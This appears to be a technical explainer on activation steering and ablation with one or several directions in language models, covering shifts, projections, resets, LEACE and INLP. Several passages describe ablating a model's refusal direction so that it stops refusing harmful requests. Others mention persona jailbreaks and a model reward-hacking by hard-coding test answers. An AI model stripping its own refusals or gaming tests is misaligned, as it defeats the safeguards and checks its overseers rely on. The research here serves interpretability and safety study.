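# Steering and ablating language models with several directions instead of one

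## The edits defined, for one direction and for k

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves while it runs, without retraining it or rewording the prompt. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, and steering edits these numbers partway through. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than 130 papers on methods of this kind. With most of these methods, researchers first find how the model represents a concept, such as honesty or refusal, and then use what they found to edit the numbers on new inputs.

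Researchers usually find a single vector. Some use several at once because they think a behaviour may be too varied for one direction to capture. Using several directions can give firmer control of the behaviour, but it can also do more damage to abilities the edit was not meant to change. Which happens depends a good deal on the kind of edit.

### Activations, directions and subspaces

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a vector h of d numbers, called the activation. In current models, d is often several thousand. Most language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running activation, called the residual stream, instead of replacing it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write one layer as two additions. The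 attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, adds its output first, and then a small neural network (the MLP) adds its own.

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so anything an edit adds stays there for later layers to read unless one of them cancels it. This also makes deletion harder, because a later layer can add the deleted component back.

A direction is a vector u of length 1. The dot product u·h measures how far the activation h extends along u, and (u·h)u is the part of h along u. Much steering work assumes that a model represents a concept as a direction and the concept's strength as the distance along it. A rank-k subspace consists of all linear combinations of k linearly independent directions, none of which is a linear combination of the others. It is a line when k = 1 and a plane when k = 2.

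Researchers estimate a direction by contrasting prompts. Arditi and colleagues averaged a model's activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, then took the difference between the two averages. This difference of means has a length as well as a direction. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists the common alternatives: the difference between a single pair of prompts, the weights of a linear classifier, or the first principal component of many differences.

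Getting k directions takes a little more. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, stack the activation differences from many contrasting pairs into a matrix and extract k directions from it in one of three ways:

- Principal component analysis subtracts the average difference first, so it picks out the ways in which the pairs vary among themselves.
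- Singular value decomposition skips that subtraction. If the pairs share a large common difference, the first singular vector points close to it.
- K-means clustering groups the differences and takes the centre of each group. With one group, the centre is exactly the difference of means.

The choice of method affects what "adding a direction" means. The top three principal components or singular vectors include the top two, but three cluster centres may not include either of the centres found at k = 2, so raising k can change every direction in the set. Wehner and colleagues point out that the first principal component, the direction of greatest variance, may not be the direction that separates examples with the property from examples without it.

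### Three edits along one direction

A shift adds a fixed vector v, scaled by a strength α:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the steering vector. Every activation receives the same push, however much of the behaviour it already carries.

Projecting out, which many papers call ablation, sets the part along u to zero:

h′ = h − (u·h)u

The amount removed now depends on the activation. One that extends 3 units along u loses 3, and one that extends 10 loses 10. Arditi and colleagues apply their shift at one layer but project out u at every layer and token position, so that the model can never represent the direction in its residual stream. They also show that permanently editing the weights to remove u from the output of every matrix that writes to the stream has the same effect. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) likewise describes deleting one direction at all 80 layers of a model, because later layers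 would otherwise write it back. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) allows partial removal by multiplying the removed part by a factor λ, where λ = 1 is full deletion and λ = 0.5 takes out half.

A reset replaces the part along u with the corresponding part of a reference activation r:

h′ = h − (u·h)u + (u·r)u

With r = 0, this edit is projecting out. However, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value to the model. One common substitute is a mean over neutral prompts.

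Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, put all three edits into one formula:

h′ = h − (part of h along v) + (part of r along v) + αv

The first and last terms alone give a shift, the first two alone project out the direction, and all four give a reset with an adjustable level. If v is the difference of means and r is the mean of the examples without the behaviour, then α = 0 sets the activation's component along v to the average for those examples, and α = 1 sets it to the average for the examples that show the behaviour. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift as pushing an activation and a reset as setting it. Repeating the same shift moves the activation further, but repeating the same reset has no further effect.

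### The same edits across a subspace

For k directions, the edits use the part of h in the subspace spanned by those directions, instead of the part along u. This part is Ph, where P is a matrix called the projector. If the directions are orthonormal (length 1 and at right angles to one another) and form the columns of a matrix U, then P = UUᵀ, and Ph is the sum of the parts of h along each of the k directions.

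Estimated directions are rarely at right angles. For independent directions in the columns of V, the projector is

P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

The middle factor corrects for overlap, so anything two directions share counts only once. *Primitive Subspaces Mediate Few-Shot Transfer in VLAs* (2026) uses this form for four classifier directions. Wang and colleagues use a pseudo-inverse in the middle, which still works if one direction is a linear combination of the others. *H-Probes* (2026) first converts the directions to an orthonormal set. All three methods give the same P, because a subspace has only one orthogonal projector, whichever directions span it.

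| Edit | One direction | k directions | What the edit adds to h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | h + αv | h + α₁v₁ + … + αₖvₖ | the same vector for every h |
| Projecting out | h − (u·h)u | h − Ph | −Ph, which varies with h |
| Reset | h + (u·(r − h))u | h + P(r − h) | P(r − h), which varies with h |

*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) uses the edit in the last row. It replaces the activation's component in a rank-8 subspace with the mean training activation's component in that subspace, which removes variation along those eight directions and leaves the mean unchanged.

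### One after another, or all at once

Deleting k directions one after another fails when the directions overlap. An example is the activation h = (3, 1, 2) with the directions u₁ = (1, 0, 0) and u₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), whose dot product is 0.6.

1. Removing u₁ takes away (3, 0, 0) and leaves (0, 1, 2).
2. That vector extends 0.8 along u₂, so removing u₂ takes away (0.48, 0.64, 0) and leaves (−0.48, 0.36, 2).

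The result has a part along u₁ again, of size −0.48, because deleting the second direction partly undid the first deletion. Deleting in the other order gives (0, −1.08, 2), which has a part left along u₂. Subtracting both original parts at once is no better. It gives (−1.56, −1.08, 2), because this removes their overlap twice.

The dot products of h with the two directions are 3 and 2.6. The projector corrects these for the overlap between the directions, which gives the coefficients 2.25 and 1.25. Since 2.25u₁ + 1.25u₂ = (3, 1, 0), the joint deletion correctly leaves (0, 0, 2), which has no component along either direction.

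Repeating the two deletions in turn converges on the result of the joint deletion. In the example, the leftover in the plane of u₁ and u₂ has length 0.6 after one round and 0.216 after two. Reich and Zalas (2023), in *Comparing the Methods of Alternating and Simultaneous Projections for Two Subspaces*, state that the worst-case error after n rounds is generally the cosine of the angle between the subspaces, raised to the power 2n − 1. For two single directions, that cosine is the size of their dot product. Convergence is quick at 0.6 but slow for directions that nearly coincide. At 0.87, ten rounds can still leave about 7% of the original length.

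Sequential deletion is safe if each new direction is orthogonal to the earlier ones, as in a well-known method from *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020). They train a linear classifier for a property, project out the directions it uses, train another classifier on what remains, and repeat until no classifier succeeds. They note that a product of projections is generally not a projection, but theirs is, because each classifier is trained only on data from which the earlier directions have been removed, and they prove that the resulting directions are orthogonal. Their code still recomputes the joint projection at each step because multiplying many matrices accumulates rounding errors.

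The result of resets also depends on their order. Ogasawara and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B Chat with directions for two traits, seeking power and coordinating with other AIs, whose cosine was 0.87. They measured the standard deviation of the power score as they changed the coordination setting. It was 0.14 when they set power last, but 1.49 when they set power first, because the later coordination edit disturbed the power score. Setting both coefficients jointly gave 1.11 in either order. The joint edit therefore removed the dependence on order, but some interference between the traits remained even though the edit set both coefficients correctly.

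### Adding k fixed vectors is adding one vector

For shifts the situation is different, and simpler. Adding vectors v₁ to vₖ with fixed coefficients gives

h′ = h + α₁v₁ + … + αₖvₖ = h + w, where w = α₁v₁ + … + αₖvₖ

The sum w is a single vector, the same for every token and every prompt. A fixed shift therefore acts along one direction, and has the same effect on later layers for a given w however many directions were summed to get it, so a larger k can help only by leading to a better choice of w.

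Adding several directions still produces a single shift, but knowing how the directions overlap can improve that shift. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (Pan, Barron and colleagues, 2026) steers a model towards chosen values, such as social justice or technical accuracy, whose directions overlap. Suppose u₁ and u₂ from the example represent two values and a user wants only the first. Adding u₁ also moves the activation 0.6 units along u₂. The paper's correction adjusts the coefficients using the Gram matrix, which is the table of dot products between the directions. Here the coefficients become 1.5625 for u₁ and −0.9375 for u₂, and the sum is (1, −0.75, 0), which extends one unit along u₁ and none along u₂.

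Two other methods also use k directions to build an edit that acts along only one. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) adds a weighted sum of the top k principal directions. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses a k-dimensional subspace to filter a vector before adding it.

The identity holds only if the vectors are added at the same layer and the same token positions, with coefficients that do not depend on the input. Vectors added at different layers cannot be replaced by their sum, because the layers in between transform the first before the second is added. When the identity holds, better results from a fixed shift at k = 5 may mean only that the search found a better single vector, since tuning k coefficients gives it more candidates to try.

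Unlike a shift, a deletion with k greater than one can change different activations in different directions. For example, projecting out the plane of u₁ and u₂ adds (−3, −1, 0) to the activation (3, 1, 2) and (1, −4, 0) to the activation (−1, 4, 0). These changes do not lie on one line, so no edit along a single direction could make both. Resets can also do this, as can other edits that vary with the activation, such as the rotation within a plane in *Angular Steering* (2025). The drawback is that enlarging a deleted subspace usually removes more of an activation, and never less, whereas the size of a shift depends on the length of w and need not depend on k.

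### Control and side effects

Comparing edits that use one direction with edits that use k requires measuring both control and side effects. Control is how reliably the edit produces or suppresses the target behaviour. Side effects are unintended changes in other behaviours and abilities. If only control is measured, a destructive edit can look successful, because a model that outputs gibberish no longer refuses requests.

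Wang and colleagues guard against this by counting a response as a success only if the behaviour changed as intended and the text is coherent. This catches collapse, but a model that stayed fluent and became worse at arithmetic would pass. Pan and colleagues measure leakage between values directly, using a judge to compare how much steered and unsteered answers emphasise the target value and the other values. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, their correction raised the rate for the target value from 55.2% to 56.8% and lowered the rate for the other values from 49.4% to 42.9%. Most of the benefit was a reduction in side effects, so measuring only the target value would have shown little improvement.

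Deletion also needs a control condition, since removing anything might disturb a model. The usual control is to delete a random subspace of the same rank. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, deleting the estimated direction cut a response mode labelled "derail" from 21 of 50 cases to 9. Deleting a random direction changed 42 of the 50 texts but only reduced the count to 19. A random subspace is a lenient control because on average it holds only k/d of an activation's squared length, about 0.24% for ten directions out of 4,096. *H-Probes* therefore adds a stricter control, which deletes the same number of top principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most.

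*Primitive Subspaces Mediate Few-Shot Transfer in VLAs* reports both quantities, and also varies k, for a robot-control model that takes images and instructions as input. The deleted subspace came from a classifier for four basic movements. Deleting it lowered success by 32 percentage points on held-out tasks and by 5 points on tasks from the training distribution. Success on the held-out tasks was 0.46 with two directions deleted, 0.30 with four and 0.27 with sixteen. When random subspaces of the same ranks were deleted, it was 0.61, 0.60 and 0.57. Both series fall by 0.03 between four directions and sixteen, so deleting the last twelve directions lowered success no more than deleting random ones would have.

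## Resetting a subspace to a reference value

Projecting out leaves zero in the edited subspace, while a reset leaves a chosen reference value there.

### Why zero is an arbitrary target

Setting a component to zero removes a concept only if zero is the value at which the concept is absent. Marshall and colleagues question whether it is, because networks typically show most behaviours to some degree and because typical activations often lie far from the origin. Suppose activations along some direction average 10 when a property is absent and 14 when it is present. Zero is then far outside the range that later layers normally receive, so they may not treat it as "absent".

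*Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) gives an example that it credits to Neel Nanda. An attention head (one of the parallel parts of an attention layer) might add the value 100 to the residual stream on every input. Its output carries no information about the input, but setting it to zero could still badly damage the model because later layers rely on the constant. Replacing the output with its mean would change nothing. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes the same problem in larger models, where zeroing even an irrelevant component can give later components inputs unlike any they normally receive.

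In *Centered Ablation*, Dang and Ngo (2026) studied the residual stream after the last layer, where activations cluster around one shared direction. In Llama-3.2-3B, the average cosine between an activation and the refusal direction was 0.32 for harmful prompts and −0.28 for harmless ones. Deleting the refusal direction therefore changed harmless prompts almost as much as harmful ones.

### Deriving affine concept editing

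Marshall and colleagues call their reset "affine concept editing". An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and plain ablation lacks the constant.

Let m₀ be the mean activation on examples without the behaviour, m₁ the mean on examples with it, and u the unit vector pointing from m₀ to m₁. The edit removes the part of h along u, then adds back a constant amount c and an adjustable amount αℓ:

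h′ = h − (u·h)u + cu + αℓu

Every edited activation now has the component c + αℓ along u, whatever it had before. Two requirements fix c and ℓ:

1. At α = 0, the average edited activation should equal m₀. Its component along u must then be u·m₀, so c = u·m₀.
2. At α = 1, the average should equal m₁. This requires c + ℓ = u·m₁, so ℓ = u·(m₁ − m₀).

Because u points along m₁ − m₀, ℓ is the length of that difference and ℓu is the difference of means itself. The two class means are identical in every other direction, so the edit can leave the rest of the activation alone. The result is

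h′ = h − (u·h)u + (u·m₀)u + α(m₁ − m₀)

The difference of means has to keep its original length here. If it were rescaled to length 1, α = 1 would no longer correspond to the level found in examples of the behaviour.

The purpose of resetting is what Marshall and colleagues call standardised control, in which a given α produces the same degree of behaviour on every prompt. A plain shift cannot guarantee this because it adds to whatever level is already present. Arditi and colleagues had also tried projecting out the refusal direction and then adding the difference of means back. With class means of 10 and 14, their method puts every activation at 4 along the refusal direction because it omits the constant c, whereas affine concept editing puts every activation at 14.

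### What a reset costs as k grows

For a rank-k subspace with projector P, the same edit is

h′ = h − P(h − m) + s

Here m is the reference activation (written r earlier, but usually a mean) and s is an optional shift inside the subspace.

The edit can be written as h − Ph + (Pm + s), which is a deletion followed by a fixed shift. Resetting 20 directions therefore differs from deleting them by one constant vector. Both edits remove all variation in the subspace, so they erase the same amount of information, and the only advantage a reset can have is moving the activations to a better location.

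The average size of the change shows how much that matters. Let μ and Σ be the mean and covariance matrix of the activations that the edit acts on, and leave out s. The edit changes h by −P(h − m), and h − m splits into (h − μ) + (μ − m). Squaring and averaging produces a term for each part and a cross term, which vanishes because h − μ averages to zero. That leaves

average of ‖h′ − h‖² = tr(PΣ) + ‖P(μ − m)‖²

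The first term, the trace of PΣ, is the total variance of the activations inside the subspace. The second is the squared distance between the mean activation and the reference, measured inside the subspace.

Only the second term depends on the reference, and choosing m = μ removes it. The first term is the variance within the subspace, and each added direction increases it by the variance along that direction, whatever the reference. For ablation, the total is this same variance plus the squared distance from the mean to the origin.

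In the example with class means of 10 and 14, suppose the classes are equally large and the total variance is 5. The overall mean is 12, so ablation produces a mean squared change of 5 + 12² = 149, and a reset to 10 produces one of 5 + 2² = 9. Now add a second coordinate, orthogonal to the first, with mean 6 and variance 3 in both classes. It carries no information about the property, but ablating it still adds 3 + 6² = 39 to the mean squared change.

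| Edit | Cost with one coordinate | Cost with both |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 149 | 188 |
| Reset to the mean without the property | 9 | 12 |
| Reset to the overall mean | 5 | 8 |

A needless direction is therefore much cheaper to reset than to delete, though it still isn't free.

Resetting to the overall mean changes the activations least, which agrees with a result in *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026). The paper proves that projecting out the difference of means is the smallest affine edit that achieves linear erasure if the activations have zero mean and an identity covariance matrix (a variance of 1 in every direction and no correlations). If the covariance is still the identity but the mean is not zero, LEACE, the general erasure theorem that *MidSteer* builds on, gives a reset to the overall mean instead. Marshall and colleagues accept a somewhat larger edit because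 they want activations typical of the absent behaviour, and the overall mean of 12 is typical of neither class.

The squared change an edit makes to an activation is an imperfect measure of the damage it does. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) reports this change as a fraction of the activation's squared length, and cautions that two edits of equal size can differ in direction and in their effects on later layers.

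### Tests along one direction

Marshall and colleagues tested affine concept editing on refusal in ten open-weight models, including Llama 3 70B. They applied the edit at every token in a single layer near the middle of each network, and chose that layer by looking at the results. They used Llama 3 70B to judge whether each response was a refusal.

With a plain shift on Llama 3 8B, the outcome still depended on the prompt. At α = 0, where a shift does nothing, the model answered a harmless request and refused a harmful one. With affine concept editing, it answered both at α = 0 and refused both at α = 1. Affine concept editing also gave steadier control than a plain shift on the other models, including some that no method fully controlled.

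The most striking result came from Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network that carries information from token to token in a running state instead of using attention. Projecting out the refusal direction reduced its output to strings of digits and word fragments, while the reset produced coherent text. Marshall and colleagues inspected the activations and found that ablation was a much stronger intervention in this model than in Llama 2. The squared-change formula predicts this when the mean lies far from zero along the deleted direction. However, their evidence for coherence is a sample response rather than a measured rate.

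They also report that control was imperfect. Values of α slightly below 0 and slightly above 1 worked best, and on Llama 3 8B control was nearly perfect only at −0.5 and 1.5. They suggest that the estimated directions may be flawed, or removing one direction may not fully erase the behaviour. In preliminary experiments, replacing the projection with LEACE did not help and often made control worse.

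Dang and Ngo later compared ablation with a reset to the harmless mean at the last layer of eight models. Ablation made Gemma-2-9B collapse into repetition on 50% of prompts, while the reset kept such collapses to 4.2% at most. Collapses had to be counted separately because two standard safety classifiers gave very different results on collapsed text, with one marking 1.7% of it as harmful and the other 98.3%.

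But the reset preserved harmless answers no better than plain ablation did on the three models where the original direction overlapped most with the average harmless activation. Dang and Ngo counted a harmless answer as rewritten if its text was less than half similar to the unedited answer. They compared the reset and plain ablation with centred ablation, which removes from the difference of means its part along the average harmless activation, then projects out what remains. On those three models, the reset rewrote 39 to 46 percentage points more harmless answers than centred ablation did, and plain ablation rewrote at most 40 points more.

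The variance term explains this. Last-layer activations vary in how far they extend along their shared direction, and a difference of means that overlaps with that direction picks up some of that variation. Resetting to the harmless mean corrects the average but still erases the variation. Centred ablation removes the shared direction from the edit, so harmless activations average about zero along the new direction and zero becomes a sensible target. However, on three models it suppressed refusal significantly less than the reset did, by 3.7 to 12.4 points. Dang and Ngo make no claim about the middle layers, where Marshall and colleagues worked.

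### Clamping and capping

Researchers often call a reset to a chosen constant "clamping". *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) defines it as h + αv − (u·h)u, where u is v scaled to length 1. This is the general formula with m = 0 and s = αv, so the user has to find a sensible level by trial instead of getting it from class means.

Capping is a one-sided version. It leaves an activation alone unless its component along u passes a threshold τ, and then sets the component to τ:

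h′ = h − max(0, u·h − τ)u

A floor raises only the values below the reference. A cap or a floor changes the activations less than a full reset does. In the example above, if the activations are distributed symmetrically around 12, capping at 12 changes them by 2.5 on average, half as much as resetting them all to 12.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies a floor, though it calls the method capping, along a direction that separates a model's default assistant persona from other characters it can play. The researchers set the floor at the 25th percentile of recorded values and needed to edit several layers at once (8 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B). Harmful responses to prompts that used a persona to get around safety training fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on four capability benchmarks. The researchers chose these settings by comparing many on the same tests, so the figures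 may somewhat overstate the benefit.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) compared caps, floors and plain shifts on Qwen3.5-27B. The model attempted programming tasks with corrupted tests that it could pass only by cheating, for example by hard-coding the expected answers. Without any edit, it cheated on 27% of them. Capping cut this to 3% or less without significantly changing the share of uncorrupted tasks it solved, while floors tended to work less well. A plain shift along an optimised vector worked best, cutting cheating to 0% while the solve rate on uncorrupted tasks rose from 75% to 82%. So a well-chosen shift can match or beat an edit that depends on the current level, at least on one model and one type of task.

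### Matching the mean, or the mean and covariance

A reset gives every activation the same value in the subspace, although real examples of the target class vary there. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) derives edits that keep some variation. These edits change only activations from the source class (say, toxic text) and move them towards the target class (non-toxic text).

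If the edited class only has to match the target's mean, the smallest affine edit is a shift by the difference of means. Matching the covariance as well requires

h′ = m₀ + W(h − m₁), with W = Σ₁^(−1/2) (Σ₁^(1/2) Σ₀ Σ₁^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ₁^(−1/2)

where m₁ and Σ₁ are the mean and covariance of the source class, and m₀ and Σ₀ those of the target. In one dimension, W is just the target's standard deviation divided by the source's. Take a source mean of 14, a target mean of 10 and a target spread half as wide. An activation at 15 moves to 11 under mean matching and to 10.5 under mean and covariance matching, while a reset moves it to 10. For normally distributed classes, the covariance-matching map is also the optimal transport map, which turns one distribution into the other with the least average squared movement.

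Singh and colleagues tested both maps on a classifier that predicted professions from short biographies, measuring how much its accuracy within each profession differed between men and women. They also used the maps to reduce toxic text from GPT-2 large.

| | No edit | Mean | Mean and covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender gap, Llama 2 7B | 0.143 | 0.139 | 0.085 |
| Profession accuracy, Llama 2 7B | 0.786 | 0.797 | 0.783 |
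| Probability of toxic text, GPT-2 large | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Perplexity, GPT-2 large | 24.66 | 28.00 | 30.7 |

Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under another language model, so higher values suggest less fluent writing. Covariance matching gave more control in both tasks, but it slightly reduced accuracy in the first and caused a larger drop in fluency in the second. In a third experiment, on dialect bias, the two maps did about equally well.

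These results suggest that two classes can differ along more than one direction. They don't show how many directions are needed, because mean matching moves activations along one direction and covariance matching can change them along every direction. Both methods also require deciding which class an activation belongs to before editing it. *Efficient Refusal Ablation in LLM through Optimal Transport* (Nanfack, Belilovsky and Dohmatob, 2026) computes the covariance-matching map within k principal components, but its formula also sets everything outside those components to the target mean, so it doesn't isolate the effect of k either.

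### When the mean is worse than zero

In older work on image recognition, however, resetting to the mean did significantly more harm than resetting to zero. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, compared the two by clamping feature maps (each the grid of outputs from one filter) one after another in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images. They computed each map's mean over the training set. Given the result, they used zero in the rest of their experiments.

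This conflicts with the squared-change formula, in which the mean always gives the smallest average change. The likely explanation is that zero is often a unit's most common value, because these networks use units that output zero whenever their input is negative. Suppose a unit outputs 0 on 90% of images and 10 on the rest. Its mean is 1, a value it never takes. Clamping to the mean gives an average squared change of 9, against 10 for clamping to zero, but it changes the unit's output on every image instead of one in ten. Morcos and colleagues warn that clamping a unit to a value it is unlikely to take could badly hurt performance.

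The residual stream of a language model has no such build-up at zero, so the 2018 result is weak evidence against resets there. It does show that a good reference should be a value the model often produces, which the mean may not be. This requirement can be harder to meet with more directions. For example, if activations form a ring in a plane, their mean is at the empty centre, even though its coordinate along either axis alone is ordinary.

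Using zero or the mean as the reference value has often made little difference in language models. When *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) disabled the five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for a set of school maths problems, performance fell by 40.6% with zeros and by 36.3% with means. The standard deviations were about 6 points, so the gap could easily be noise. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the two methods on grammar tests across seven models. In five of them, the performance drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999, and the mean activations were close to zero, so both edits set nearly the same value. The correlation was only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose means are often well away from zero. Checking how far the means are from zero is an easy way to tell whether the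 choice matters.

The reference can also be a constant chosen to minimise the model's loss, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) finds by starting from the mean and adjusting it.

### Resets of more than one direction

Affine concept editing, Dang and Ngo's comparison and both capping studies edit one direction at a time. Meek and colleagues list editing a subspace as future work. Wang and colleagues vary the number of directions, k, on language models, but their suppression edit sets the component in the subspace to zero. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* resets a subspace to a mean, but only at rank 8.

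Experiments that clamp the features of sparse autoencoders come closest to testing a series of values of k, the number of directions. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, each with its own direction. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) suppressed hazardous biology knowledge in two small Gemma models by setting chosen features to a fixed value whenever they were active.

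In their case study, setting a feature to zero had no noticeable effect on the model's answer, even though zero should be an ideal reference because it is the value of an inactive feature. They needed a value of about −20 to change the answer reliably. Clamping 10 features disturbed the model's predictions on ordinary web text less than clamping 20 or 50 did for similar amounts of forgetting. The number of features made no clear difference on unrelated exam questions.

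Two later studies of the same kind also found that adding more features eventually stops helping. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) reports the best balance at 20 features, because 10 sometimes removed too little and 30 began to hurt other abilities when the clamp was strong. In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), the best number was no higher than 50. These edits push features to negative values they never normally take, and only on inputs that activate them, so the results may not apply to resetting a subspace to a typical value.

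None of these studies varies both the number of directions k and the reference value for the same behaviour. Setting a larger subspace to zero removes more variation, but it also moves the average activation further from its normal value. Resetting the subspace to its mean would avoid that shift. Some of the damage that seems to come from using more directions may therefore come from setting them to zero.

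## What erasure theory says about the number of directions

The number of directions an edit needs depends on its goal. An edit achieves linear erasure if no linear classifier can predict a given property from the edited activations better than a constant guess. For this goal, the number is known exactly, and it is smaller than early work suggested.

### Equal means and zero covariance

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that linear erasure holds exactly when every class has the same mean activation. The proof starts from the fact that a linear classifier's average score on a class equals its score at the class mean. Under a convex loss, such as the cross-entropy that most classifiers minimise, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at its average score. A linear classifier therefore does no better on the real activations than it would if every activation sat at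 its class mean. If the means are equal, it can't beat a constant guess, but if they differ, a small weight along the difference is enough to do so.

An equivalent condition is that the activation has zero covariance with membership in each class. If class j makes up a fraction pⱼ of the examples and has mean mⱼ, and the overall mean is μ, this covariance is pⱼ(mⱼ − μ). It is zero for every class only if all the class means equal μ.

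The guarantee covers convex losses but not accuracy. Suppose three examples of one class have the values 0, 0 and 3, and three examples of another all have the value 1. Both classes average 1, so logistic regression outputs a constant. But a threshold at 0.5 classifies five of the six examples correctly.

### At most K − 1 directions for K classes

An affine edit h′ = Ah + b multiplies each of these covariances by A, so it erases the property exactly when A maps every vector mⱼ − μ to zero. Each of the K classes gives one such vector, and the vectors sum to zero when weighted by class size. At most K − 1 of them are therefore linearly independent, and the edit only has to remove the subspace they span.

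A two-class property therefore needs one direction, the difference of means δ = m₁ − m₀. Eighteen parts of speech need at most 17 directions. The number can be lower. For example, three classes whose means lie on one line need only one direction.

The number of directions needed for linear erasure depends on the labels, not on how complicated the concept is or how many dimensions the model has. Refusing and complying are two classes, so removing one direction linearly erases the distinction at any given layer. The model may still refuse, because this erasure limits only what a linear classifier can detect. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) cautions that a model's decisions can depend on a concept that such a classifier can barely detect.

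### The smallest edit that erases

Many edits remove the required subspace, and they differ in what they do to the rest of the activation. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the affine edit that erases the property with the smallest average squared change. For two classes it is

h′ = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The part after the dot is a single number, so the edit moves every activation along δ. However, it measures how far to move along a different direction, Σ⁻¹δ. An edit that measures along one direction and moves along another is an oblique projection. With more classes, LEACE first rescales the activations so that they have a variance of 1 in every direction and no correlations (whitening), then projects out the subspace of class differences at right angles, and finally undoes the rescaling.

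An example with two coordinates shows why the oblique version changes the representation less. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.8. The class means differ only along (1, 0), so x₂ by itself carries no linear information about the class.

Orthogonal removal sets x₁ to 0 and leaves x₂ unchanged, which produces an average squared change of 1. LEACE instead replaces x₁ with its best linear estimate from x₂, which is 0.8x₂, so the activation becomes (0.8x₂, x₂). This reduces the average squared change to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The new first coordinate carries no linear information about the class because it comes entirely from x₂.

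The oblique projection can lengthen activations. In the example, (0, 1) becomes (0.8, 1), which is 28% longer. When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer, this growth sometimes caused numerical overflow. They fixed this by blending in some of the orthogonal projection, which never lengthens activations, and the blend still erases the property.

According to *MidSteer*, by Gaintseva and colleagues, the LEACE formula reduces to ordinary projecting out, h − (u·h)u with u = δ/‖δ‖, when the activations have a mean of zero and an identity covariance matrix. For a two-class property, it follows from the formula that somewhat weaker conditions are enough. The activations must average zero along δ, and their position along δ must be uncorrelated with their position in every direction perpendicular to it. The example fails the second condition because its covariance is 0.8.

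Gaintseva and colleagues also extend the theory from erasing a property to swapping its two classes. Doubling the amount that LEACE removes reverses the difference between the class means. Under the same assumptions, this edit becomes the reflection h − 2(u·h)u, so swapping two classes takes one direction, just as erasing the property does.

A smaller edit isn't necessarily a better one for steering, though: LEACE often worsened Marshall and colleagues' control of refusal.

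### Why iterative nullspace projection removes more

Before LEACE, a common way to erase a property was iterative nullspace projection (INLP), from *Null It Out*. INLP trains a linear classifier, projects out the directions its weights span, and repeats until no new classifier can predict the property. For a two-class property, each round removes one direction.

INLP can need many rounds because a classifier's weights usually don't point along the difference of means. In the two-coordinate example, a classifier fitted by least squares has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹δ, which is (1, −0.8). Subtracting 0.8x₂ improves the classifier by cancelling variation that the coordinates share, but deleting the classifier's direction leaves 62% of the length of the mean difference. A second classifier can still use the difference that remains, and deleting its direction removes the rest of the activation.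 INLP has then removed both coordinates, at an average squared change of 2, although deleting one direction would have been enough to erase the property.

In real models the gap is much larger. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on word embeddings (vectors that each stand for one word) labelled male-biased, female-biased or neutral. A linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%. They concluded that dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions span the gender subspace. By the K − 1 bound, two directions would have been enough for their three classes, so the larger number is a result of the algorithm, not of how the embeddings represent gender.

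*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared those 35 rounds with a single projection along the difference of means. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and disturbed the similarities between other words less, although INLP scored better on one test of biased word associations. For 18 parts of speech in BERT, an early language model, Belrose and colleagues found that LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and a classifier still did better than guessing the most common class. The same problem affects experiments that delete INLP subspaces in running models. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), INLP often reached the limit of 256 directions before the classifiers fell to chance.

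### Removing the same directions with different side effects

Two edits that remove the same directions can have different side effects. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLINCE, a method that chooses among such edits to protect a given task. SPLINCE makes the smallest edit that reduces the activations' covariance with the unwanted property to zero and leaves their covariance with the task label unchanged.

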